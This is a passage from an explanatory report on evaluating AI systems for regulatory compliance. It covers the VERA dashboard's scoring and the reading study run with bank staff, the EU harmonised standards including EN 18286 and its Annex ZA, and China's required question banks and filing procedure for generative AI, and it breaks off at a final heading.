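Statisticians who rank countries have faced the same difficulty for decades. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. The OECD recommends methods other than a weighted average if a surplus in one area must not make up for a deficit in another.

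The Trust Factor allows such offsetting. If every attack on Llama had succeeded, its cyber resilience score would have been 0, but the gauge would still have read 53.3 and stayed orange.

A simple alternative is to set a minimum for each requirement that matters. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a high average can conceal errors in amounts or account numbers. The software has to stay within a separate limit for each critical kind of error, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The paper offers an argument and no test data, but the idea is easy to apply to VERA's figures. With a minimum of 0.40 for cyber resilience, Llama and Gemma would fail, because even the top of their confidence interval (0.355 to 0.395) is below the limit. Qwen would fail by more,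 and only Mistral would pass. The bank would still have to justify the 0.40, but it would be debating how many successful attacks it can tolerate, which is more useful than debating weights.

### Requirements without a benchmark

VERA uses other methods for the six COMPL-AI requirements that have no benchmark. Named human reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility against written criteria, and staff fill in forms for three others. VERA labels these five results as attestations so that readers can distinguish them from measurements.

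The sixth is environmental impact, for which VERA records the energy used by the test run. Llama's run took 85 minutes and used 0.0169 kilowatt-hours. That number is accurate, but it mostly shows that the test itself used little energy. The Act's documentation duty concerns the energy consumption of the model, and COMPL-AI's form covers training. A bank that downloads an open model may be unable to find either figure. Quériaux and colleagues therefore present the reading as additional evidence and not as a full measure of environmental impact.

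### What the reading study found

To test whether the dashboard helps people read results, the team recruited staff at the bank. Each participant used the raw files to answer six factual questions about a finished evaluation of Mistral 7B, then used VERA to answer six matched questions. Fourteen people started and ten finished. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, most of whom knew little about the AI Act.

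| What participants had to find | Correct from raw files (of 10) | Correct on the dashboard (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest requirement | 3 | 8 |
| A requirement's score and confidence interval | 6 | 8 |
| The benchmarks behind a result | 5 | 8 |
| How many benchmarks had run | 7 | 3 |
| How many results fell in each band | 1 | 9 |
| One of the model's raw answers | 5 | 6 |
| Total (of 60) | 27 | 42 |

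Seven participants did better on the dashboard, three did equally well and none did worse. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the dashboard had no effect, is .016. That is the lowest possible value for this test when only seven people's results change (2 × 0.5⁷).

Most of the gain was on two tasks, finding the weakest requirement and counting the results in each band. The dashboard shows both answers directly, whereas people using the files have to compare the scores and apply the thresholds themselves. That is a good reason to build a dashboard, but it also means that readers absorb the bank's thresholds along with the results.

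Participants did worse with the dashboard than with the log files when asked how much had been tested. The totals and the p-value of .289 imply that six answered correctly only from the files and two only on the dashboard, a split that chance could easily produce among ten people. Still, the dashboard could plausibly make counting harder, because it groups the benchmarks under requirements while the log lists them line by line. The team concludes that a full list of benchmarks should be one click away. An approver needs that list because a score of 0.75 from one small benchmark deserves less trust than the same score from five.

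The median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but the p-value was .064, above the usual cut-off of .05 for statistical significance. These are times for looking up a single fact, although the paper's abstract presents them as the time needed for a responsible-AI assessment.

The study's design also favours the dashboard. Everyone used the raw files first and could learn from the experience. The dashboard questions came with a link to a page already filtered for the answer. The team had planned to alternate two sets of questions between the two conditions, but because of dropouts, eight of the ten people who finished answered the same set with the dashboard, and that set may have been easier.

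With ten participants and these flaws, the study is reasonable evidence that AI researchers can find facts more easily on VERA's screens than in log files. It provides very little evidence about the managers and compliance staff the team built VERA for. The only participant from outside research, perhaps through lack of interest, gave up on seven of the twelve questions and got one right in each condition.

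The study also did not test approval decisions. Each question had one correct answer in the files, whereas an approver has to decide whether a weakness is acceptable in a particular product. None of the four published runs was used in a release decision. Quériaux and colleagues want to repeat the study with compliance and risk staff, asking them to make decisions instead of answering reading questions.

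Participants also overestimated how easy VERA was to use. They gave it 4.11 out of 5 for launching a run alone, but only five of the nine who tried managed it.

### How people use summary scores and automated advice

Research on other groups suggests how approvers might use a gauge like this. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. A low score could block a model's release, but a high score didn't guarantee it. People working on products and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions. One scientist became "very nervous" when colleagues called a model ready to launch based on a benchmark.

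This is reassuring, but most of those interviewed were researchers and engineers, who know how benchmarks go wrong. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Amsterdam city employees, including managers and policymakers as well as technical staff, about choosing language models. The approvers at BNP Paribas probably have more in common with some of these employees. The employees struggled to connect a benchmark score with their own use of a model, and said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model.

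Someone who did that with VERA's gauge would choose Mistral, which leads Llama and Gemma by 0.6 points, even though it has the worst scores of the four for toxicity and capabilities. The city's overview makes this mistake less likely because it rates factuality, honesty, bias, energy use and cost separately and has no overall score.

A green gauge also works as a recommendation. People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

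Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied automation bias in *Check the box!*, using a dashboard that recommended job applicants and sometimes made mistakes. Participants warned about system errors checked the applications more thoroughly. Those reminded that they were responsible for the decision did not, although responsibility had reduced automation bias in earlier flight simulations. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warning users about errors and showing them less aggregated data. If the results carry over to model approval, naming a manager as accountable won't be enough to make that manager check the data behind the gauge, and a fallback warning on the gauge might do more.

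*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which banking and HR professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow the advice of an AI that had not been programmed to be fair as of one that had. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Both experiments concern decisions about people, whereas approving a model is slower and involves several colleagues. But a business manager who wants to launch a product has a similar reason to accept a favourable score.

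Disclaimers may not help much. *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons' paper on its safety benchmark, lists things that could go wrong with the benchmark, including users not reading the disclaimers, users misunderstanding how the scores are displayed, and scores being shown without their uncertainty. One proposed remedy is to test the display on the people who will use it, which VERA's team has not yet done.

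After approval, a score may go on to support other claims. Many companies keep their compliance records on platforms that cover several laws and standards at once. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, examined the code of two EU-funded platforms for small firms, including their own. When a user answers one question, the software copies the answer and the attached evidence to every question that it treats as related. They estimate the number of resulting claims as:

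A ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

Here F is the number of laws and standards, and k is the average number of links between a question and those in other frameworks. With four frameworks and three links, one answer supports about ten claims, and nobody reviews the copies separately. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, a security scan that covered one of a product's three components is used as evidence for four claims about the whole product. They analyzed software design and haven't measured how often such errors happen. VERA includes its fallback warning in the exported file. But if a bank attached that file to a "yes" on such a platform, anyone reading a copied answer would have to open the attachment to learn that the robustness test never ran.

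## The European harmonised standards for high-risk AI

VERA uses its own score bands because the AI Act contains none. Every company that sells a high-risk system has the same problem, and the EU expects harmonised standards to solve much of it. The first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has given a presumption of conformity since October 2026. Its public draft sets out how providers should organise their testing but leaves them to decide what result is good enough.

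### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its formal request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was more than a year before legislators adopted the Act. The request covers ten areas. Eight correspond to requirements for the AI system, from risk management to cybersecurity, and the other two are conformity assessment and the provider's quality management.

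EN 18286 is so far the only standard to have gone through the whole procedure. JTC 21 drafted it, and CEN opened the draft to public enquiry in October 2025, when people outside the committee could comment through their national standards bodies. After revisions, those bodies held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July.

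The Commission then had to decide whether the text was good enough to cite. Its officials don't write the standards, but they attend JTC 21's meetings to point out problems early, and the Commission reviews the substance of each finished standard against the Act. It approved EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

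Companies often overlook this last step. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", and that only citation gives a standard its legal effect. In July 2026, the certification firm BSI was promoting EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This claim was about three months early, and it was too broad because the standard covers only a small part of the Act.

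The other main standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. A "pr" before a standard's number means it is a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Part of the Act | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | In development |
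| prEN 18283 | Bias | Article 10(2)(f) and (g), through prEN 18284 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | In development |

Supporting standards will cover event logs and methods for evaluating language and computer vision systems.

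### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and records that a company uses to control its work. Many companies already have one based on ISO 9001, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. CEN-CENELEC's public draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality more narrowly as fulfilling regulatory requirements. Under that definition, a hiring tool that satisfies its customers is still of poor quality if it breaks the Act.

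Committees revise drafts after the enquiry, so the adopted text may differ in places from the October 2025 draft. The draft's main requirements are below, with the kind of record an assessor could ask the provider of the nursing tool to produce.

| Clause of the draft | What the provider must do | What an assessor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 Compliance strategy | Choose how to meet each requirement of the Act, and justify any method outside the cited standards | The reasons for relying on a particular benchmark |
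| 7.2 Competence | Work out which skills are needed and document that staff have them | The qualifications of whoever checks for discrimination |
| 8.4 Verification and validation | Test the system against limits written into a test plan | The plan, the results, and what the provider did about failures |
| 9.2 Supply chain | Set criteria for suppliers and check what they deliver | Checks on the language model the tool is built on |
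| 9.3 Changes | Review planned and unintended changes | What happened to the results when that model was updated |
| 9.4 Monitoring after sale | Collect information from use, including from affected people | Complaints from rejected nurses |
| 9.5 Serious incidents | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident | The procedure, and the date of each report |

Only clause 8.4 is mainly about testing. It requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result. The provider of the nursing tool might require the tool to find at least 95 per cent of suitable applicants, both overall and among those returning from a career break. An assessor could then check that the provider wrote down these limits before running the test, that the benchmark resembles the applications the tool will receive, and that somebody acted on the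 0.51 result for returning mothers. The log of an automated benchmark run would be one of many useful records for these checks.

The same provider could also set the limit at 60 per cent, meet it easily and keep perfect records. The draft gives an assessor some grounds to object, because test plans must suit the intended purpose and the system's requirements must cover those of the law. But the standard contains no figure to cite, so the assessor would have to argue that 60 per cent is too low.

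### Annex ZA

A table at the back of the standard, Annex ZA, determines how far the presumption of conformity extends. It lists provisions of the Act and the clauses of the standard that correspond to them. These are some of the rows in the draft:

| Provision of the Act | Subject | Clause of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Drawing up technical documentation and keeping it current | 8.7.1 |
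| Article 17(1)(d) | Procedures for testing before, during and after development | 8.4 |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management system | 8.1, if the system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2) | Adapting quality management to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |

The table covers all thirteen points of Article 17(1) but has no rows for Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15. A provider that follows clause 8.4 can therefore claim the presumption of conformity with Article 17's requirement for test procedures, but not with Article 15's requirement for accuracy, even if the tests under clause 8.4 measured that accuracy.

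Annex ZA pairs articles with duties that the provider has to carry out, whereas clause-to-test mappings such as those in COMPL-AI and Promptfoo pair them with measurements of a model or application. The rows of Annex ZA therefore can't be averaged into a score. The annex also identifies gaps in coverage, as in the row for Article 17(2). Promptfoo's AI Act preset assigned tests to a ban on police cameras, although those tests couldn't examine the ban, and marking it "not covered" would have been more accurate.

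Anyone can publish a clause-to-test mapping, whereas consultants appointed by the Commission examine each Annex ZA. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) describe this review in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* and warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and invites litigation. The draft of EN 18286 was vague about the opening sentence of Article 17(1). It said the standard covers that sentence "to the extent the obligations are covered by Article 17", which is circular. Elsewhere, the draft gave the standard on conformity assessment the same number as the one on datasets, presumably by mistake.

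One advantage of mapping clauses to tests is that a failed COMPL-AI benchmark is evidence of a fault in a particular model. By contrast, a provider can satisfy every clause in Annex ZA with a tool that works badly, as long as it has procedures for finding and correcting the faults.

### Why the draft avoids binding references

Standards often require readers to follow other standards, which they list in clause 2 as "normative references". If the Commission cites a standard, its normative references also become part of the route to the presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard refers to them. Clause 2 of the draft of EN 18286 states that it has no normative references.

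According to Smith, the drafters did this on purpose so that companies can conform to the standard without adopting particular technical methods. The draft, for example, requires a risk management system but states that prEN 18228 "can be used for this, in whole or in part". In standards, "can" marks a possibility, "should" a recommendation and "shall" a requirement.

Timing was probably another reason to leave binding references out of EN 18286. In October 2025 the risk management standard was still a working draft, and a binding reference to it could have delayed EN 18286 until that draft was finished. Without such references, the Commission could cite EN 18286 before any of the others. However, a provider can conform to EN 18286 without using any of the standards on risk, data or accuracy. Annex ZA limits this problem because the presumption of conformity for the risk management system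 holds only if that system complies with Article 9.

By contrast, JTC 21's dataset standard contains normative references to its bias standard, so a provider that wants the presumption of conformity with the dataset rules will have to follow at least parts of both.

### The drafts on accuracy, robustness, bias and data

People outside the committees can learn little about the drafts that matter most for testing. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) states in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, and it advises readers who want details to contact their national standards body. The best public evidence of what these drafts contain is an annex to the draft of EN 18286 that describes how the standards fit together.

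According to that annex, the drafts mainly supply methods. Part 2 of prEN 18229 contains methods for testing accuracy, and the two evaluation standards offer "frameworks and methods" for language and vision systems. The bias standard has "foundational concepts and requirements" for dealing with bias in datasets and systems. The annex doesn't mention a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups. The standards could still contain such numbers, but clause 8.4 would make little sense if the other standards already set general pass marks, because under it the provider has to define limits for its own tests.

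General pass marks would also be hard to write, since each of these standards has to cover hiring tools, exam proctoring and credit scoring. The accuracy standard will most likely help the nursing tool's provider choose a metric and calculate it properly, but leave the provider to set the 95 per cent pass mark. The provider would then have to justify that figure for nursing posts, and would need a different argument for, say, a tool that shortlists surgeons.

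### Fixed tests or process requirements

There is a good case for fixed tests. If every hiring tool had to reach the same minimum score on the same test, a hospital could compare two products directly, and a small company would know when it had done enough. Providers couldn't pick an easy benchmark, and an authority could establish a breach by rerunning the test. China already fixes pass rates for generative AI. Bisconti and Galisai prefer general standards without thresholds, but even they accept part of this argument. They write that without shared methods, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and assessors would struggle to compare cases.

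Their objection is to a single threshold for all uses. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in software that helps doctors make diagnoses. The difficulty exists even within one sector, because some metrics depend on where the customer uses the tool. Precision, the share of a tool's picks that are suitable, can be written as:

precision = (r × s) / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

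Here r is recall, s is the share of applicants who are suitable, and f is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool wrongly passes. The second of the two nursing tools compared earlier had a recall of 0.80 and passed 80 of 950 unsuitable applicants, so f is about 0.084. Its precision was 33 per cent when 5 per cent of applicants were suitable. At a hospital where half the applicants are suitable, the same tool would have a precision of about 90 per cent. It would therefore fail a standard requiring 80 per cent precision at the first hospital but meet it at the second.

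Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose two layers. General standards would define families of tests and the evidence to keep, and sector profiles would set the thresholds. A profile for clinical triage, for example, could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity over a stated range of disease rates, and confidence estimates that are reliable across demographic groups. This seems the best answer in principle, since it would give hospitals comparable results without applying their thresholds to banks. But the ten areas in the Commission's request are all general. Until someone writes a profile for hiring, for example, and gets agreement on what counts as a suitable applicant, providers of hiring systems set their own thresholds.

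Critics of process requirements usually object that a company can meet them on paper, by holding review meetings and filing minutes, without changing the product. Some of the measures that Bisconti and Galisai suggest would make this harder, because they give outsiders something to check. Providers could be required to report how much their results vary between runs and on different hardware, to supply the test environment in a form that lets someone else repeat the test, and to publish a list of the functions they haven't yet tested, with a date for each. If the nursing tool's provider reported a recall of 0.96 and an assessor repeated the test and got 0.81, the provider's meeting records would do little to show that the tool conforms.

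Fixed tests don't entirely prevent compliance that exists only on paper. A developer can train a model on a public test, and passing it may then be as little evidence of conformity as a policy nobody reads. A workable standard would probably specify the test method, let sectors set the limits and withhold some test data from providers.

### Private committees and fundamental rights

Some critics object more to who writes the standards than to what they contain. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) argue that legislators have handed decisions about fundamental rights to private bodies that voters cannot remove. For example, a standard on hiring tools might allow the share of suitable applicants missed to be up to three percentage points higher for women than for men.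 The people who wrote it would have made a decision about equality, even if they expressed it in statistical terms.

Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. Both can lodge a formal objection under the EU's general rules on standardisation, but the Commission decides what to do about it. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, yet Berendt and colleagues cite legal scholars who find that the court doesn't review whether the standards are valid. Firms could prove compliance in another way, but the extra cost and uncertainty usually lead them to follow the standards, so on this view the standards are in practice law made without a legislature.

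The critics' second point is that committee work takes a lot of expert time, which large international companies can provide more easily than charities or trade unions. Article 40 of the Act directs participants to seek a balanced representation of interests, but Berendt and colleagues note that this wording is weak and that it didn't apply when the Commission issued its request in 2023, because the Act was not yet in force. The consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC have also complained that industry dominates the process.

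Defenders of expert committees also have some evidence. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), experts from ANEC, a consumer body, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection. But one consumer body's involvement in one standard doesn't show that the committee as a whole is balanced. The alternative to expert committees also has difficulties, since a parliament is poorly placed to decide technical details such as how to calculate a confidence interval.

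The draft of EN 18286 gives some support to the critics. Its most detailed passages on the people affected by AI are in Annex A, which describes how to consult them from the start of a project and how to obtain their consent before measuring a system's effects on them. Annex A is informative, so it imposes no requirements. In the main text, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties. An example underneath, about systems that recruit or manage workers, calls it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". A recruitment company could skip the consultation and still conform, because neither an example nor a "should" is binding.

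The dispute over committees is connected to the one over thresholds, though neither side mentions this much. If standards set no limits on errors or bias, the committee leaves the hardest value judgements to the provider, who makes them in a technical file that the public can't read. The objection that a committee of experts lacks the legitimacy to decide how many women a hiring tool may wrongly reject applies at least as strongly to the tool's manufacturer.

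### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, took these concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* summarises two of the complaint's main points, that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests.

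The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She asked the Commission how it reviews the standards during and after drafting, and how transparent and inclusive the process is. Her office also inspected Commission documents. The case closed on 25 November 2026, and the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more.

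The European Ombudsman published the announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), two days later. Anjinho wants the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. The suggestions aren't binding, and the Commission doesn't run CEN or CENELEC, although it funds some of their work and decides which standards to cite. The finding on meaningful review weakens the claim that private committees have the last word, but the request confirms that outsiders see too little of what happens before that review.

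Secrecy also puts small companies at a commercial disadvantage. A company that can spare an expert can send one to JTC 21 to learn which accuracy metrics will count in December 2027. A start-up with six employees usually can't spare anyone, so it has to wait for the public enquiry or guess.

### Internal control or an outside assessor

When standards are written as process requirements, it matters more who checks the process. For the nursing tool, one company sets the limit, chooses the benchmark, runs the test and decides whether the result is acceptable. EN 18286 adds procedures to each of these steps but does not involve anyone outside the company. The draft also lets the provider decide how often to repeat the validation.

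Berendt and colleagues consider this incompatible with independent oversight, particularly in employment, education, migration and law enforcement. They call for the involvement of affected communities and for mandatory third-party audits, repeated at intervals because an update can change how a system behaves. An outside auditor has less reason to accept a convenient limit, and can find out whether a documented procedure is used in practice by talking to the staff responsible for following it. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from mandatory audits, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

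Supporters of internal control point first to cost, which weighs most on small providers. Another reason, given in Recital 125 of the Act, is that professional certifiers have experience in product safety, whereas a hiring tool poses different kinds of risk. Legislators therefore limited outside assessment, at least for an initial phase. An assessor who has always examined lifts may not be much better than the provider at judging whether a hiring tool treats returning mothers fairly. Authorities can still investigate after the sale, and a provider that signs a false declaration of conformity takes a legal risk. Some critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, say the Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

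The case for outside assessment seems stronger, at least for the systems that can do the most harm, because the standards set no thresholds and so leave nearly everything to the provider's judgement. Outside audits would make the evidence more trustworthy, but assessors would also have no thresholds for deciding how good a result has to be. Two notified bodies could look at the same recall of 0.85 and reach opposite conclusions, each with good reasons.

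Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems through internal control only if there are harmonised standards or common specifications for Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 covers only one sentence of those articles, so its citation has not made internal control available. If the other standards come too late and the Commission adopts no common specifications, these providers will have to use a notified body.

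### Working without the missing standards

The first citation came almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to citation. If the accuracy standard took as long, its enquiry would have to begin by about December 2026 for the standard to be cited before the requirements start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027. Providers also need time to put a standard into practice, so even a citation that met the deadline might come too late to help them much. Raposo's view is that postponing the deadlines has only given the EU more time.

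Meanwhile, providers can use any other evidence, such as certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard. Much of the work for that certification will carry over to EN 18286, because the draft of EN 18286 borrows from ISO/IEC 42001 in several places. The draft copies the clause on documenting nonconformities word for word and modifies the clauses on quality policy and on reporting concerns.

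An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a provider meets the Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not entirely match the Act, which left it outside the harmonised set. The European Commission says it requested a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, while EN 18286 is about meeting the Act. An annex to draft EN 18286 lists the corresponding clauses of the two standards and leaves the entry for the regulatory compliance strategy blank. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the nursing tool's provider shows a hospital that an auditor has examined how the company manages AI. It doesn't show whether the company meets Article 17, and it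 is even weaker evidence of the tool's accuracy.

The draft of EN 18286 sets out how to use such evidence. Clause 4.4.3 lets a provider rely on other standards or on "other technical specifications or solutions", which would include a benchmark suite. The provider must then list the requirements that the cited standards don't fully cover, justify the measures it used for them, and supply objective evidence that it meets each one. The draft gives the example of a maker of fall detectors that uses a technical solution based on an in-depth risk assessment of that particular use.

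The nursing tool's provider could include COMPL-AI's scores in such a file, but would have to show why a model's answers to exam questions with added typos indicate how the whole tool treats a misspelt application. It would probably be easier to add spelling mistakes to a few hundred real applications and test the tool on those.

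## China's required question banks for generative AI

China's regulators have published a test for chatbots and other generative AI services. It sets pass marks, which European standards are likely to leave to providers. A company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and put a sample of them to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of those risks. The company sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which also tests the model before the service opens to the public.

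### The filing procedure

The legal basis is Article 17 of China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services, which requires providers to carry out a safety assessment and file with the regulator if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers almost any generative AI product open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers.

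The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes how to file a model. The company submits its safety assessment report, list of blocked keywords, test questions and other documents. It also gives officials test accounts, some with its content filters on and some with them off. The provincial office of the regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and tries again. If it passes, the national office does its own review and then issues a filing number, which the company can display. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration, without an assessment report.

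From April 2024 to the end of 2025, 748 services completed the filing and 435 apps or functions registered, according to the regulator's figures in MLex, a regulatory news service.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registration or a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms merely register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them. The Guangzhou guide fits Sheehan's description better, because under the guide's procedure officials test the model before they issue a number.

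### The figures in the two texts

A national committee on cybersecurity standards released the first detailed requirements, TC260-003, in February 2024. Their successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published English translations of both documents under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the first in 2024 and the second in 2026.

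| Item | Figure | Place in GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | 31, in five groups | Appendix A |
| Questions for testing generated content | At least 2,000, with at least 50 on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14 | Appendix B |
| Sample of those questions | At least 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | Appendix B |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
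| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500, of which the tester samples at least 300; the model refuses at least 95% | Appendix B |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500, of which the tester samples at least 300; the model refuses at most 5% | Appendix B |

The five groups of risks are content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2).

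"GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one, though *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes this standard as one that providers must satisfy. That is probably right in practice, because a company needs the regulator's approval and the standard was written to support the filing. But of the figures in the table, only the 90 per cent rate is in the main text, along with a general duty to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and answer the rest. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks both appendices as informative. The refusal rates were requirements in TC260-003, so the new standard is looser on paper.

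The refusal tests correct a weakness in the content test. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that declined every question would score 100 per cent on content. But it would fail on the questions it must not refuse, where it may decline at most 15 out of 300. Those questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by blocking everything that sounds political.

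Unlike COMPL-AI, Appendix B doesn't average the results. A model that refuses only 93 per cent of the questions it should refuse fails the whole output safety item, however good its other answers are.

### What a 90 per cent pass rate allows

If a tester samples 1,000 answers, up to 100 of them may contain a listed risk. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers and most users ask about other things, so this doesn't mean that one in ten answers on a licensed chatbot is bad. Suppose a service has 10 million users who each ask five questions a day, and one question in a thousand resembles those in the test. The model then receives 50,000 risky questions a day and, at a failure rate of 10 per cent, gives 5,000 bad answers. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), so the national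 total could be much higher.

Fewer of these answers should reach users, because the standard applies the 90 per cent rate to the model's raw output, before any filter. This is sensible for testing the model, but the standard does not specify a pass rate for the finished service.

A model slightly over the limit could also pass by chance. One that answers 11 per cent of such questions badly would pass a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six. Neither text limits how often a company may repeat the test. With five independent samples, the same model would have about a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once.

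A single rate for all 31 risks can also hide complete failure on some of them. The seven risks to other people's rights include privacy violations and harm to someone's physical or mental health. With the minimum of 20 questions each, they make up 140 of 2,000 questions, or about 70 in a sample of 1,000. A model could get all 70 wrong and still score 93 per cent if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test might not detect this either, because its questions only have to cover the first two groups of risks. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm whenever a user raised the subject could therefore meet every numerical limit for output.

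### Who runs the test and who sees the results

The company writes the questions, and under TC260-003 it could also run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report had to be signed by the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments, though the legal representative could also sign as one of those managers. Unlike a COMPL-AI score, the signed report made named people answerable for the result.

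A company that missed a requirement could still submit its report. It had to explain the failure, and either prove that another measure was equally effective or describe its plan for meeting the requirement. The regulator then decided whether that was good enough.

The regulator publishes successful filings but not failed ones, and companies rarely publish their test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model. The companies may have tested the others privately, as filing requires many of them to do, but a customer can't tell whether a filed chatbot scored 90 or 99 per cent.

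### Training data, keywords and monitoring

Much of the standard concerns how the company builds and runs the service. Before collecting training data from a source, the company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection and filter everything before training. Appendix B suggests manually checking at least 4,000 items, of which 96 per cent should be acceptable, and using software to check at least a tenth of the data, with a pass rate of 98 per cent. The company also needs consent to use personal information and someone in charge of intellectual property.

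The appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly. Once the service is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. It must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and reassess the model after important updates.

These duties cover some of what a test before launch would miss, such as new kinds of attack. But in its introduction to the standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

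### What the regulators test

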